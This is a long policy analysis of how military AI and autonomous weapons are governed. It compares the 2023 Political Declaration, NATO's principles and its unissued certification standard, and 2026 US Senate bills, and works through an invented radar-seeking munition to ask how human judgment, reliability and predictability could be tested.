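A *voluntary commitment* is a government's public promise that does not itself create a legal duty. A *shared principle* is a quality that several governments want in their systems, such as reliability, with each government deciding what it requires. A *certification standard* specifies what an assessor must examine and when to issue a certificate. For the example munition, a commitment would be "we will test it rigorously" and a principle would be "it will be reliable". A standard might require 300 flights and 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below 5 percent. If a government ran no tests at all, an outsider could tell that it had broken its commitment, but would need the standard to judge whether any tests it did run were good enough.

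The labels overlap in practice. The declaration calls its own measures "principles", and NATO's members "commit" to theirs.

Neither the Political Declaration nor NATO's principles change the law. Steene and Jenks (2023), in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, write that the declaration does not change or add to endorsing states' legal obligations. Of the two, only Shawn Steene, a Pentagon adviser on autonomous weapons, helped develop the declaration. Chris Jenks was an Army legal adviser. Principles of this kind may still become law. HCSS (2025), a think tank in The Hague, noted that a United Nations expert group was considering whether to refer to some of them in a new instrument on autonomous weapons, which could be legally binding.

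### The ten measures

The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (November 2023 text, Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan) lists ten measures that states "should" implement. It does not specify what would prove compliance, so the right-hand column below is an inference from its wording.

| Measure | What a state would have to show |
|---|---|
| A. Military organisations adopt and implement the measures | Rules that bind the forces, and proof that units follow them |
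| B. Appropriate steps, such as legal reviews, keep the use of AI lawful; states also consider how AI could protect civilians | A working legal-review procedure or equivalent, and a record of the thinking on civilians |
| C. Senior officials effectively and appropriately oversee the development and deployment of high-consequence AI, including weapons | The officials' names, the systems they oversaw and what they decided |
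| D. States take proactive steps to minimise unintended bias | Analyses of data and models, and the corrections that followed |
| E. Relevant personnel exercise appropriate care | Written duties for developers, commanders and operators, and action against neglect |
| F. Relevant defence personnel can understand and audit methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation | Complete files, and an audit by staff able to follow them |
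| G. People who use AI, or approve its use, have enough training to judge its limits and to avoid trusting it too readily | Training records, and exercises in which operators catch the system's mistakes |
| H. Systems have explicit, well-defined uses and designs that fit them | A written statement of each use, and a design that follows from it |
| I. States test systems rigorously for their defined uses throughout their lives, and check that self-learning systems keep their critical safety features | Test reports for each use, and monitoring results after updates |
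| J. Appropriate safeguards reduce the risks of failure, for example by letting people deactivate a system that misbehaves | Trials in which the safeguards work, including under jamming |

Six of the ten measures contain the word "appropriate" or "appropriately". Steene and Jenks explain that testing and safeguards should become stricter as the consequences of failure grow. This makes sense for a text that covers payroll systems and decision-support software as well as weapons. It also means the state that wants a weapon decides how serious a failure would be, and therefore how much testing is enough.

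Measure C follows the American senior review, which Steene and Jenks give as an example of the measure, but it is much looser because a state can choose which systems have "high-consequence applications", which officials oversee them and when. It covers development and deployment but not use, which other measures address. Measure F gives outsiders no right to see anything. According to Steene and Jenks, it concerns audits by a state's own defence personnel and does not suggest that anyone else should be able to conduct one.

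The declaration probably covers the example munition, even though JSP 936 might not. The declaration describes AI as the ability of machines to perform tasks that would otherwise need human intelligence, and its first example is recognising patterns.

None of the Declaration's ten measures requires a person to control each use of force. The introduction calls for a "responsible human chain of command and control", measure G concerns the judgment of users and commanders, and measure J gives deactivation as one example of a safeguard. A munition that nobody could recall after launch might therefore satisfy all of them, as long as its owner considered the 30-minute timer and the 10 km by 10 km search box appropriate safeguards.

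### What changed after the February draft

The version the United States launched in February 2023 had twelve practices, according to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a note for the American Society of International Law. No government had publicly endorsed that version when the note was published that October.

The duty closest to human control became weaker in the final text. Under the draft, quoted in Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy*, states should "design and engineer" military AI so that people could disengage or deactivate a system that showed unintended behaviour, in addition to other safeguards. In the final text, deactivation is only an example of how a state might respond. A state that built the munition without an abort command would have contradicted the draft's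 plain wording, but under the final text it could argue that the timer was enough.

The draft also asked states to discuss how to apply the practices when exporting military AI, and it included a clause on keeping human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The final text omits that clause and does not mention exports.

The first endorsements came within weeks of the October note. The softer wording may have helped attract them, but the timing alone does not show this, because allies had also had eight months to consult their own ministries.

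### Endorsements, meetings and the American position

Vice President Kamala Harris announced on 1 November 2023 that 32 states had endorsed the Political Declaration. Twelve days later, 45 countries had joined the United States, including Australia, Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, as Wang reported in the South China Morning Post. China had not joined. By the first plenary meeting, on 19 and 20 March 2024, 54 states had endorsed the declaration, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024).

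That meeting brought 161 participants from 60 countries to the State Department. They planned three working groups, chaired by Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States. The organisers of a later side event at the United Nations described the follow-up as exchanges between experts, shared best practice and help for states that need to build expertise (UN Web TV, *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*). Neither account mentions assessing whether states comply. Endorsing states promised to release "appropriate information" about their implementation, but the declaration sets no format or date.

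The American position is now less clear than it was in 2023. A separate series of summits, called Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), produces non-binding texts. The United States was one of about 60 countries that backed the 2024 "blueprint for action" in Seoul. At the 2026 summit in A Coruña, Spain, only 35 of 85 countries signed a commitment to 20 principles, and neither the United States nor China was among them, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. Several of the United States' closest NATO allies did sign, including Britain, Canada, France, Germany and the Netherlands, the technology site Capacity reported.

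The A Coruña text includes measures that the declaration lacks. In the copy from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, states are to keep audit trails throughout a system's life and have a mechanism for reporting incidents. With the example munition, other users could learn more from a report of one strike on an airport radar than from another statement about rigorous testing.

The United States' refusal to sign the new text in A Coruña did not formally withdraw its endorsement of the 2023 declaration, but it does raise doubt about how much weight the present administration gives to such texts. The reported American effort in Geneva to remove a reference to "reliable" operation from a United Nations draft raises the same doubt, because measure I of the declaration calls for rigorous testing of safety and effectiveness.

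### NATO's six principles

NATO's 2021 AI strategy commits the alliance and its members to six principles, which apply to every type of AI application and at every stage of its life:

- *Lawfulness*: they develop and use AI in accordance with national and international law, including humanitarian and human rights law as applicable.
- *Responsibility and accountability*: they apply "appropriate levels of judgment and care", and "clear human responsibility" ensures accountability.
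- *Explainability and traceability*: applications are appropriately understandable and transparent, with checks at NATO level, national level or both.
- *Reliability*: applications have explicit, well-defined uses, and testing covers their safety, security and robustness within those uses.
- *Governability*: applications allow appropriate interaction between people and machines, the detection of unintended consequences, and steps such as deactivation when a system misbehaves.
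- *Bias mitigation*: developers and users take proactive steps to minimise unintended bias.

NATO's principles closely resemble the Political Declaration. Steene and Jenks describe the declaration's measure on bias as very similar to NATO's principle, and both derive from the Pentagon's 2020 AI principles. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that many governments reached the same view independently.

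NATO's wording on responsibility is also easy to misread. The US directive calls for appropriate levels of *human* judgment over the use of force. NATO's principle calls for judgment and care in developing and using AI, but applies the word "human" only to responsibility. It therefore ensures accountability for an attack but not human control over it.

Research for NATO describes control more fully. *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, by Boardman and McNeish, builds on six dimensions that a NATO research team developed: a person's freedom to choose among courses of action, ability to influence the system, time to decide, understanding of the situation, understanding of the system, and ability to predict what the system will do. Boardman and McNeish work at the British defence ministry's science laboratory, but their paper is not official policy.

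NATO's principles cover some of these dimensions better than others. Governability deals with influence over a system, and explainability with understanding it. Well-defined uses make its behaviour easier to predict. The principles do not explicitly mention time to decide, freedom of choice or knowledge of the situation, although a generous reader could find all three in "appropriate human-machine interaction". Suppose the munition has a working abort command but its operator sees the chosen target only two seconds before impact. The operator can deactivate the system, in line with the governability principle, but has almost no time to do so.

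Boardman and McNeish also argue that people cannot always supervise a system in real time, for instance when an enemy cuts communications. They can then control it only in advance, by limiting where, when and how it acts. The munition's box and timer are such limits. NATO's principles require a defined use but include no test of whether limits set before launch can adequately replace an abort command.

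### The review board and the certification standard

The NATO official David van Weel told Air & Space Forces Magazine early on that "principles are nice, but they need to be verifiable as well". He wanted allies to be able to take AI to test centres around the alliance, which would check it against common protocols and standards.

NATO made its Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board responsible for turning its principles into practice. Each member state nominates one person, who may come from government, a university, a company or civil society. According to a summary NATO published in October 2022, the board has three functions: producing practical toolkits, guiding NATO's own organisations and supporting member states. These functions do not include approving or rejecting particular systems. The board's work must also not "raise unnecessary barriers" to adopting AI quickly.

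The board's main product was to be a certification standard. The board met on 7 February 2023 to start work, and NATO (2023) announced that the standard would be complete by the end of that year. It was meant to help companies and institutions check new AI and data projects against international law and NATO's values. It would include quality controls and turn the principles, particularly governability, traceability and reliability, into "concrete checks and balances".

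There is no public sign that NATO met the deadline or has issued the standard since. In May 2024, a NATO adviser gave a public presentation, *Responsible AI and data exploitation at NATO* (Nguyen, 2024). Its list of milestones from 2021 to 2024 included the creation of the board but no certification standard. In July 2024, six months after the deadline, NATO's revised AI strategy still listed "a growing range of standards, assessment templates, review processes" among its desired outcomes, and stated that the alliance needed to understand better which bodies could test, accredit and certify AI.

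The delay appears to have continued. In *Encoded Bias*, an opinion piece written for the NATO Association of Canada after December 2025, McDermid described the certification framework as still in development and found no overarching NATO standard for monitoring bias mitigation. She also described a 2026 paper from NATO's research organisation that proposes a way to assess systems against all six principles, but she pointed to an unresolved trade-off between reducing bias and keeping a model accurate.

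The plans for the standard leave three further matters open or only partly settled.

The standard could cover weapons, since NATO's 2023 announcement doesn't exclude them and the principles apply to all AI. According to NATO's summary, the alliance's plan for autonomous systems also aims for clear ways to introduce AI-enabled systems in line with the principles. But the standard would bind only NATO's own organisations. Member states, which own nearly all the alliance's weapons, could choose whether to use it, so it might apply to very few weapons in practice. When NATO announced the standard, the alliance was piloting AI in cyber defence, climate change and image analysis.

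The 2022 summary makes NATO's own bodies responsible for complying with the certification standard once it exists, and has project owners periodically assess themselves against the principles. It does not name an independent certifier. Without one, a certificate would carry little more weight than the assurances officials sign in the US review.

NATO planned a "process standard", which governs how an organisation works rather than how well its product performs. Such a standard could require a munition's developers to set a maximum error rate, test against it and keep the results, but let them choose the rate. One developer could choose 1 percent and another 10 percent, and both could earn the same certificate.

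No system is publicly known to hold a NATO responsible-AI certificate, which is what one would expect if NATO has not issued the standard.

### A munition shared by two allies

Suppose one NATO member, the owner, has reviewed and approved the example munition. A neighbour, the borrower, wants to use 40 of these munitions from its own coast but has not done a review. Both states have endorsed the declaration.

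The declaration gives the borrower very little. Its measures apply to each state's own forces, and its audit measure covers each state's own personnel, so the borrower has no claim to the owner's files. The draft clause on exports might at least have put the subject on the agenda for talks, but the final text omits it.

NATO's principles are more helpful, but they allow verification and validation "at either a NATO and/or national level" without specifying which nation. The borrower could argue that the owner's national tests are enough. On a stricter reading, the principles bind each ally for the AI it considers deploying, and the borrower is about to deploy this munition.

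| What the owner has | What the borrower can use | What it must still do |
|---|---|---|
| Test results | The raw data, where conditions match | Test against the transmitters on its own coast |
| Legal review | The factual analysis and reasoning | Apply its own treaties and national law |
| Limits on the search | Trials of the box and timer on the same model | Check that its munitions run the same software |
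| Abort command | The design | Test it with its own radios and crews |
| Operator training | The course materials | Train and examine its own operators |
| Decision to accept the error rate | Nothing | Decide whether it accepts the rate |

A borrower needs more than the news that the munition passed its tests. In the owner's 100 trial flights, the munition attacked a civilian transmitter twice. Suppose a civilian transmitter was within range in only 20 of those flights, so that the error rate when one was present was 10 percent. If 80 of every 100 flights along the borrower's coast pass near a civilian transmitter, the same rate would produce about eight such attacks per 100 flights, four times the owner's figure. The real number could be far from eight, because two errors in 20 flights are compatible with a true rate of roughly 1 to 32 percent. A borrower that received only the overall figure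 of 2 percent could not make this estimate.

The owner's legal opinion does not settle the question for the borrower either, because Article 36 binds each party that adopts a weapon. Whether a short loan counts as adoption is arguable, but a force that plans to fire the munition has probably adopted it. Allies also belong to different treaties, as Steene and Jenks point out when they explain why the declaration refers to "applicable" law. The borrower may therefore have promised to avoid a use that the owner's lawyers accept.

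National rules are often stricter than the alliance's principles. If the United States borrowed a munition from an ally, the munition would still need senior approval before fielding, unless the deputy secretary of defense waived it. If Britain borrowed one that contained AI, a senior officer would have to be satisfied that it met British policy. Both countries could use the ally's review as evidence, but they would still have to make their own decision.

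Some officials want to reuse more of the earlier checks in software security. Nathan Anderson, a digital policy adviser at the US Mission to NATO, said the alliance should be able to "inherit" software's existing security accreditation, according to AFCEA's *NATO and EDA Eye 2030 Deadline for Cloud, AI and Emerging Technology* (2026). Reusing accreditation saves work when two allies install the same code in similar networks. An approval of human control is harder to reuse, because it also depends on who operates the weapon, what they have learned, how well their radios work and what else is transmitting nearby.

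A finished certification standard could still help the borrower. If both allies used it, the owner's file would be in a familiar format and the borrower would know which steps the owner had followed. The borrower would also need the results of those steps to judge the munition for use on its own coast.

### Whether soft commitments change anything

Supporters can point to how fast this language has spread. NATO adopted its principles the year after the Pentagon adopted its own, and states outside the alliance, such as Bahrain, have endorsed the declaration. A treaty would have needed ratification, and the consensus rule has held back negotiations in Geneva for years. Steene and Jenks themselves call the declaration "only a first step".

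There are also signs of practical effects. The Pentagon has been preparing versions of its responsible-AI toolkit, an interactive online checklist, for other agencies and allies, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon developing ‘Responsible AI’ guides for defense, intelligence, interagency*. The NATO Innovation Fund's *NIF Responsible Investment Strategy 2026* (2026) names NATO's principles as a guide for the fund's investments in start-ups. A small defence ministry that has never reviewed an AI weapon would benefit from a ready-made list of questions, even if nobody checked its answers.

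Critics reply that a government can endorse such a text without changing what it does. When 60 countries backed the Seoul blueprint, experts told The Japan Times (2024) that nothing guaranteed they would follow it. An official of the Stop Killer Robots campaign, which wants a treaty, called the first version of the declaration "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years". The campaign worries that voluntary measures replace binding ones, because a government that has endorsed ten measures can claim to have dealt with the problem.

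*NATO and Emerging Technologies* (2026), a study of the alliance's innovation policy, describes the principles as a way to convince private firms that NATO is ethical and trustworthy. NATO could still take the principles seriously, but the wish to reassure firms gives it a reason to publish them whether or not anyone tests weapons against them.

Governments have the strongest incentives to cut corners in an arms race. At A Coruña, the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments face a "prisoner's dilemma" in which each would like responsible restrictions but does not want to limit itself while its adversaries go ahead. In that situation, a promise that nobody can verify does little to reassure the other side. The declaration may work better among allies, who are not trying to outgun each other and who gain from being able to trust one another's weapons.

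The critics have the stronger case on present evidence. The texts have gained endorsements, but these do not show that any state has tested or rejected a weapon as a result. The supporters' claim would be easy to check if endorsing states published whether they have a legal-review procedure, which office oversees high-consequence AI, and whether the procedure or the oversight began after the endorsement. These facts would reveal nothing about particular weapons, and states could publish them under the existing promise to release "appropriate information".

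## Whether human judgment can be tested

A tester can fail a weapon on human judgment only if someone has decided how much judgment is enough. None of the four documents sets that amount. Each instead uses a word such as "appropriate", and governments and campaigners apply that word to different nouns.

### Three phrases for the human role

The American directive requires a weapon's design to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The glossary does not define the phrase, but the requirement covers only what the design permits, not what people do with the weapon. Because it refers to the use of force in general, it does not require a decision about each target, and a commander's judgment before launch can count, as can an operator's afterwards.

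Britain's 2022 policy, which Boardman and McNeish quote, opposes weapons that would operate without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement throughout their lifecycle". Britain has not defined *context-appropriate human involvement* either. The policy lets the level of control vary but treats the ability to exercise human judgment over a system's outcomes as essential. Involvement is broader than judgment over the use of force because it also covers the people who design, test and update the weapon.

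*Meaningful human control* is the most common phrase in international debate. Article 36, a campaign group named after the treaty provision on weapon reviews, popularised the phrase, but it has no agreed definition. Human Rights Watch wants a treaty banning weapons that by their nature select and engage targets without such control. It prefers "control" to "judgment" because control includes both the mental decision and the physical act needed to prevent harm. A NATO research group adopted a working description of human control that is easier to test. It requires that people can make informed choices in time to influence a system, whether to cause an effect they want or prevent one they don't.

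The phrases can lead to different verdicts on the same weapon. Suppose a version of the example munition has no radio, so nobody can recall it after launch, and has a trained classifier, so JSP 936 clearly applies. It passes its reviews for use over an empty desert, but a commander then wants to fire it along a busy coast.

| Standard | Over the desert | Along the coast |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate levels of human judgment | Could pass, because the commander chooses the place, time and class of target | Could still pass, because the design has not changed |
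| Context-appropriate human involvement | Could pass, if the team has set out who is involved and accountable | Not yet, because the team must re-examine both for the new context |
| Meaningful human control, on a strict reading of Human Rights Watch's wording | Fails, because nobody can act after launch | Fails for the same reason |

These verdicts are interpretations, and another careful reader could dispute any of them. The NATO group counts limits set in advance as a form of influence, so the munition might meet the group's description of control when used over the desert. Two definitions of control can therefore lead to verdicts that differ as much as the verdicts on control and judgment do.

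### Whether a weapon can fail an undefined standard

American diplomats told the United Nations talks in 2016 that the right level of human judgment changes with the weapon's environment. Boardman and McNeish describe practical problems that support this view, such as that one person may have more systems to supervise than they can follow. Any single level would be wrong for some weapons. Requiring an operator to approve every shot would prohibit the automatic mode of a ship's missile defences, but a rule loose enough to allow that mode would be too loose for a munition that spends half an hour searching near an airport.

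Human Rights Watch objects that neither version of the directive makes clear what an appropriate level of human judgment is or who will determine it. A programme can therefore describe whatever judgment its weapon allows as appropriate. The group also noticed that the 2023 text deleted several references to "control", a word the United States had repeatedly opposed in multilateral meetings. A Pentagon official told campaigners that the word had raised questions about what control means and how it differs from judgment. That is a fair reason to define both words, but the department deleted references to control and did not define judgment.

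A munition that searched without any limit on time or area would fail the American standard, because the directive requires limits that match commanders' intentions. A weapon whose trained operators could not understand its controls would also fail. The standard is harder to apply to a weapon whose limits, display and abort command all work some of the time. Two officials could disagree about whether such a weapon allows appropriate human judgment, and the directive's text would not help them settle it.

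Even if the right level of human judgment differs between weapons, officials could write one down for each weapon, as they could with error rates. The directive asks for something similar in other areas. According to the text Scharre annotated, the under secretary for research and engineering must oversee "concrete, testable requirements" for the parts of a weapon that are not AI, and work with the chief digital and AI officer on similar requirements for the AI principles. The descriptions of these tasks don't mention human judgment, which depends on software, radios, screens and training together.

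### Five parts that a review can examine

The directive requires several things that support human judgment and that testers can examine one at a time, although it does not define the standard as a whole.

*Limits on time and area.* Testers would fly the munition with its navigation working normally, jammed, or fed false positions, and record how far it strayed from the 10 km by 10 km box and whether it attacked anything after 30 minutes. If it stayed within its limits on all 60 flights under a given set of conditions, they could be 95 percent confident that it would break them on fewer than 5 percent of flights under those conditions. Passing would not show that the commander chose the limits well, since the munition could stay inside its box and still attack an airport radar there. The commander's intentions also have to be written down before the flight, or a programme could later describe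 almost any flight path as intended.

A readable interface should make clear which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will perform by itself. Testers could pause a simulated mission at random moments, ask operators what the munition will do next and what they need to do, and score their answers for accuracy and speed. Good scores would show that trained people understand the display in a test room, but not that a tired operator would understand it with eight munitions on one screen. A clear display can also leave out the most important fact, such as a civilian airfield beside the target.

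An operator may understand a display perfectly and still be misled by it. A test of status feedback compares what the screen reports with what the munition is actually doing. Engineers would introduce faults, such as a failed sensor or a frozen position signal, and measure how often and how quickly the screen reported them. A pass means that the operator receives accurate and timely information about the munition, but not that the operator knows what it is about to hit. For example, the message "Attacking emitter 3" can be accurate whether that emitter guides missiles or airliners.

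To check the means to deactivate a weapon, testers would send abort commands at different distances and levels of jamming, and count how many took effect. But a command that always works may still come too late. In an invented example, the operator sees the radar the weapon has chosen 20 seconds before impact, and the command takes 2 seconds to arrive. An operator who needs 11 seconds to recognise a mistake and respond will stop the attack with 7 seconds to spare, but one who needs 25 seconds will be too late. Testers therefore have to include the operator in the test as well as the radio, and report the slow responses along with the average.

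The services must certify that operators have had suitable training. A test could combine a written examination with simulated missions in which the munition makes mistakes. Skills fade, and a software update can change how the munition behaves after the operator has trained on it, so a certificate should expire after a set period and after any significant update.

Passing all five tests would not show that people exercise judgment when they use a weapon. Each test covers something necessary for judgment, but an operator could have accurate information, a working abort command and a valid certificate and still approve whatever the munition does.

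### A trial of operators' decisions

Before a weapon is fielded, the three senior officials must verify that its interfaces, procedures and training "have been demonstrated" to allow appropriate judgment. The directive does not specify how to demonstrate this, but a controlled trial could do so. The following example, in which all the figures are invented, shows what such a trial could establish.

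Testers assign 80 certified operators at random to two groups of 40. Each operator supervises ten simulated missions. The munition attacks an enemy radar in seven missions and a civilian transmitter in the other three, which come at unpredictable points. Both groups have the same status display and abort command, but only one has a map of known civilian transmitters.

| Group | Attacks on civilian transmitters stopped | Attacks on enemy radars stopped |
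|---|---|---|
| With the map | 90 of 120 (75 percent) | 28 of 280 (10 percent) |
| Without the map | 12 of 120 (10 percent) | 28 of 280 (10 percent) |

The operators without the map stop both kinds of attack equally often, so they cannot tell them apart. Although they are in the loop or on it and press the button, their decisions protect civilian transmitters no better than stopping one attack in ten at random would. Diplomats at the United Nations talks have called this *nominal human control*. Boardman and McNeish describe it as an illusion in which people lack the time, understanding or ability to affect a system in an informed way. They add that such a person may serve as a "moral crumple zone", absorbing the blame for a machine's behaviour without having been able to change it.

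Reviewers can fail a weapon on human judgment in at least one way, by testing whether its operators can tell attacks that should continue from attacks that should stop. If operators do no better than chance, their supervision adds no judgment, whatever level the department considers appropriate. The weapon might still be acceptable because of limits the commander set beforehand, but the programme could not then count the operator as a safeguard.

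The group with the map is harder to assess. In the munition's trial flights, about 2 percent of attacks were on civilian transmitters. At that rate, 1,000 attacks would include 20 on civilian transmitters. These operators would stop 15 of those, but they would also stop 98 of the 980 attacks on enemy radars, so about 87 percent of their interventions would be mistakes. A commander who saw only the wasted munitions might tell operators to intervene less often, which would remove much of the protection the trial had demonstrated.

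Such a trial could also overstate how well operators will do in service. Three missions in ten went wrong in the simulation, so the operators had reason to expect errors. In combat they might watch 50 correct attacks before the first bad one, and by then they may have stopped looking closely. Testers could check this by running a longer trial with rarer errors. They should also treat the sample as 40 people per group rather than 120 bad attacks, since an operator who misses one error is probably more likely to miss the next.

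Officials would still have to decide whether stopping 75 percent of bad attacks is enough, preferably by setting a minimum before they see the results. "Appropriate" would then refer to something that another reviewer could measure.

### When the radio link fails

Suppose the munition with a radio is ten minutes into its search when jamming cuts the link.

| Part | With the link | Without the link |
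|---|---|---|
| Limits on time and area | The timer and navigation system enforce them | The timer still works, but the area limit may fail if the enemy also jams satellite navigation |
| Readable interface | The screen shows what the munition is doing | The screen shows the last report, which it should mark as old |
| Feedback on status | Current | None |
| Means to deactivate | Works if the operator is quick enough | None, unless the munition stops by itself |
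| Certified training | The operator can recognise errors and intervene | The operator can only predict what the munition will do |

The designers have to decide in advance what the munition does when it loses the link. If it ends its search, the enemy can defeat every munition with a jammer, but if it carries on, nobody can stop it for the remaining 20 minutes. As a compromise, they could let it continue for five minutes, or only in the part of the box that the commander considers free of civilian transmitters.

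The directive permits any of these designs. A munition that cannot finish within its limits must end the engagement or obtain further operator input, but losing the link does not by itself break a limit. The directive's requirement for human judgment then applies mostly to the commander's decision before launch. Boardman and McNeish mention preset responses and abort criteria as forms of such prior control, provided that mission planners account for the moral, ethical and legal contingencies that could arise.

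That condition is demanding even for a short flight. At minute 15, an airliner with an engine fire diverts to a small airfield inside the box, and the airfield switches on a radar that is normally off. Headquarters knows this, but the information is not available to the munition. A planner could have excluded the area around the airfield, but only if they had thought of this possibility beforehand.

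A test of prior control would therefore put commanders rather than operators in the simulator. Testers could give each commander 20 proposed launches with realistic intelligence. In some, the box would contain a civilian radar or be likely to contain one before the search ended. Testers would record how often the commander refused the launch, shrank the box or shortened the search when the intelligence justified it. If commanders approved nearly every proposal, that would undermine the argument that they exercise judgment before launch. This test could not cover events its designers had not imagined either, which is a reason to keep the period without a link short.

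### The Senate's attempt to spell out the standard

On 10 June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved an annual defence bill that would put a more detailed standard into law. As Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reported, the committee kept the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and added that systems must let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. It then listed what this involves:

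- human operators can supervise the system;
- there are ways to intervene or end its use of force;
- fail-safe mechanisms enable manual control;
- the people in control receive adequate monitoring data;
- the system keeps records of the data and logic behind its selection of targets;
- it operates in compliance with international law, the rules of engagement and department policy.

The U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) lists the provisions in its contents as one section on policy for autonomous weapons and another on human oversight of the use of force. According to Liang, the bill would also write the senior review into law and make the director of operational test and evaluation responsible for ensuring that weapons work as anticipated against enemies who adapt. The bill is not hostile to autonomous weapons, since the committee urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

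The requirements for supervision, intervention and monitoring data are close to what testers can already examine. The fail-safe requirement is the hardest for the example munition to meet. If the fail-safe is needed because of jamming, an operator cannot take manual control by radio. A munition that simply stopped might be safe but still not meet the requirement's wording, which calls for "manual control".

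Liang found that the committee's text largely follows a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and includes substantial portions of another by Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat and former Navy combat pilot. Kelly's bill, the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026), defines ultimate human responsibility as the ability to exercise "informed human agency", meaning the ability to understand the context in which the weapon operates, to supervise, intervene in or terminate its use of force, and to ensure that it complies with the law. But the bill requires supervision, intervention and fail-safes only "when appropriate given system design", and all its design requirements apply only "to the maximum extent practicable".

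Under that wording, the version of the munition without a radio might comply. Its developers could argue that supervision is not appropriate for a design with no link, even though they left the link out themselves. Some flexibility is hard to avoid, because a flat requirement for supervision would ban every autonomous munition that nobody can contact after launch, however tightly its timer and search box confined it. A better qualifier would require developers to show why the weapon needs to work without supervision and what takes the place of supervision.

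Under Kelly's bill, the department could not field a weapon capable of selecting and engaging targets without human supervision unless the director of operational test and evaluation certified that the weapon allowed for ultimate human responsibility and had passed its tests. The director's review would include an independent team that tried to jam, deceive or manipulate the weapon. This veto would go well beyond the 2023 directive, which lets the director's office advise on a weapon but not block it. By contrast, Small Wars Journal (2026) described the measure that Kelly added to the committee's bill as codifying the 2023 policy.

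Kelly's bill would also give the director 18 months after it becomes law to publish test standards for the AI in autonomous weapons, including benchmarks for "human-machine team performance". Such benchmarks could provide the threshold that a trial like the one with the map lacks. For training, the bill calls for regular checks that operators can still identify targets manually, certification in working with autonomous systems as well as operating them, practice without satellite navigation or reliable communications, and retraining when software changes. These duties would require a well-staffed test office, but Liang reported that the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

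The committee did set one fixed level of human involvement. Its text would prohibit using autonomy and AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had separately proposed a ban that covered the targeting of nuclear weapons, but the committee's text does not go that far. The ban shows that legislators can write an absolute rule when they agree that nothing would justify an exception, though they have not reached that agreement about a munition that searches for radars.

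The shorter House version would require the Pentagon to update its policies on autonomous weapons and military AI, as Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems* also reported. The Pentagon would have to consider many of the same issues, but Liang judged the text less specific and more deferential to the department. The president had already ordered a new directive, so the House text would add a legal duty to consider these issues without dictating how to resolve them.

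Neither version had become law by late November. The House first rejected the rules for debating its bill, by 224 votes to 198 on 30 June, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). It passed the bill by 216 to 212 on 22 July. In the Senate, a motion to limit debate on whether to take up the committee's bill failed on 14 July, with 50 votes in favour and 46 against. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reported on 17 November that the Senate had not returned to the bill. After Thanksgiving, the leaders of the two armed services committees were still working on a compromise, according to Defense Daily's *Defense Watch*.

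If Congress does not pass a final text before 3 January 2027, both bills expire. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in the November elections, and Greenberg Traurig expects Reed to be in line to chair the Senate committee. The senator whose bill supplied most of the committee's language on human judgment would then be well placed to reintroduce it.

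## Predictability and reliability of machine-learning weapons

A commander who launches the example munition has to predict what it will do. This is harder if engineers have replaced its signal library with a classifier. A classifier is software that learns from recorded examples to sort signals into military and civilian. Engineers can read a library entry by entry, but a trained classifier contains no written rule for telling a warship's radar from a ferry's, so they learn what it does mostly by testing it.

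### Four properties that can come apart

*Reliability* is how consistently a system does what it should under stated conditions. *Predictability* is how well people can tell in advance what it will do in a particular case. *Robustness* is how well it handles inputs its designers did not plan for. *Explainability* is how well people can find out why it produced a particular result.

A munition can be reliable but unpredictable, for example if it attacks a civilian transmitter on one flight in 1,000 and nobody can tell which flight it will be. The UK Ministry of Defence accepts in its description of autonomous systems that their individual actions may be unpredictable even if their overall activity is predictable.

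A munition can also be predictable but unreliable. If its classifier always mistakes one model of airport radar for a military radar, the munition is unreliable on any coast where an airport uses that model. But a commander who knows about the fault can draw the search box to exclude the airport. A frequent fault that people can foresee may therefore matter less for human control than a rare one they can't.

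Robustness and explainability also vary independently of reliability. A classifier that makes no mistakes over a desert is reliable there, but it is not robust if it fails when two radars transmit at once. One that gets a tenth of all signals wrong, with or without jamming, is robust against jamming but unreliable. The old signal library was explainable because engineers could trace each mistake to an entry. If nobody had updated it for ten years, however, it might have been wrong more often than a classifier whose decisions nobody can explain.

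Reliability also involves two error rates, and lowering one tends to raise the other. A classifier typically scores each signal and treats those above a cut-off as military. In a hypothetical example, a cut-off of 70 out of 100 leads to attacks on civilian transmitters in 2 flights out of 100 and misses 5 percent of enemy radars. Raising the cut-off to 95 almost eliminates the attacks on civilian transmitters but misses 30 percent of the radars. The U.S. Department of Defense allows for this trade-off in its definition of failure, which states that minimising failures does not mean "never engaging targets". A test report that gives only one of these rates is therefore incomplete.

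### What the directive and JSP 936 require

| Property | US directive | JSP 936 |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Plans to establish it before development; tests that assess it before fielding | Performance targets for the operating context, demonstrated with confidence that matches the risk |
| Predictability | Sufficient confidence that the weapon will "function as anticipated" against an enemy who adapts | Outputs need not be entirely predictable, but teams must limit the system's behaviour |
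| Robustness | AI that withstands real-world conditions, "adversarial attacks and spoofing" | Defined and demonstrated responses to reasonably expected inputs outside the design |
| Explainability | Technologies and data sources that relevant personnel can explain | Enough understanding for each group's role |

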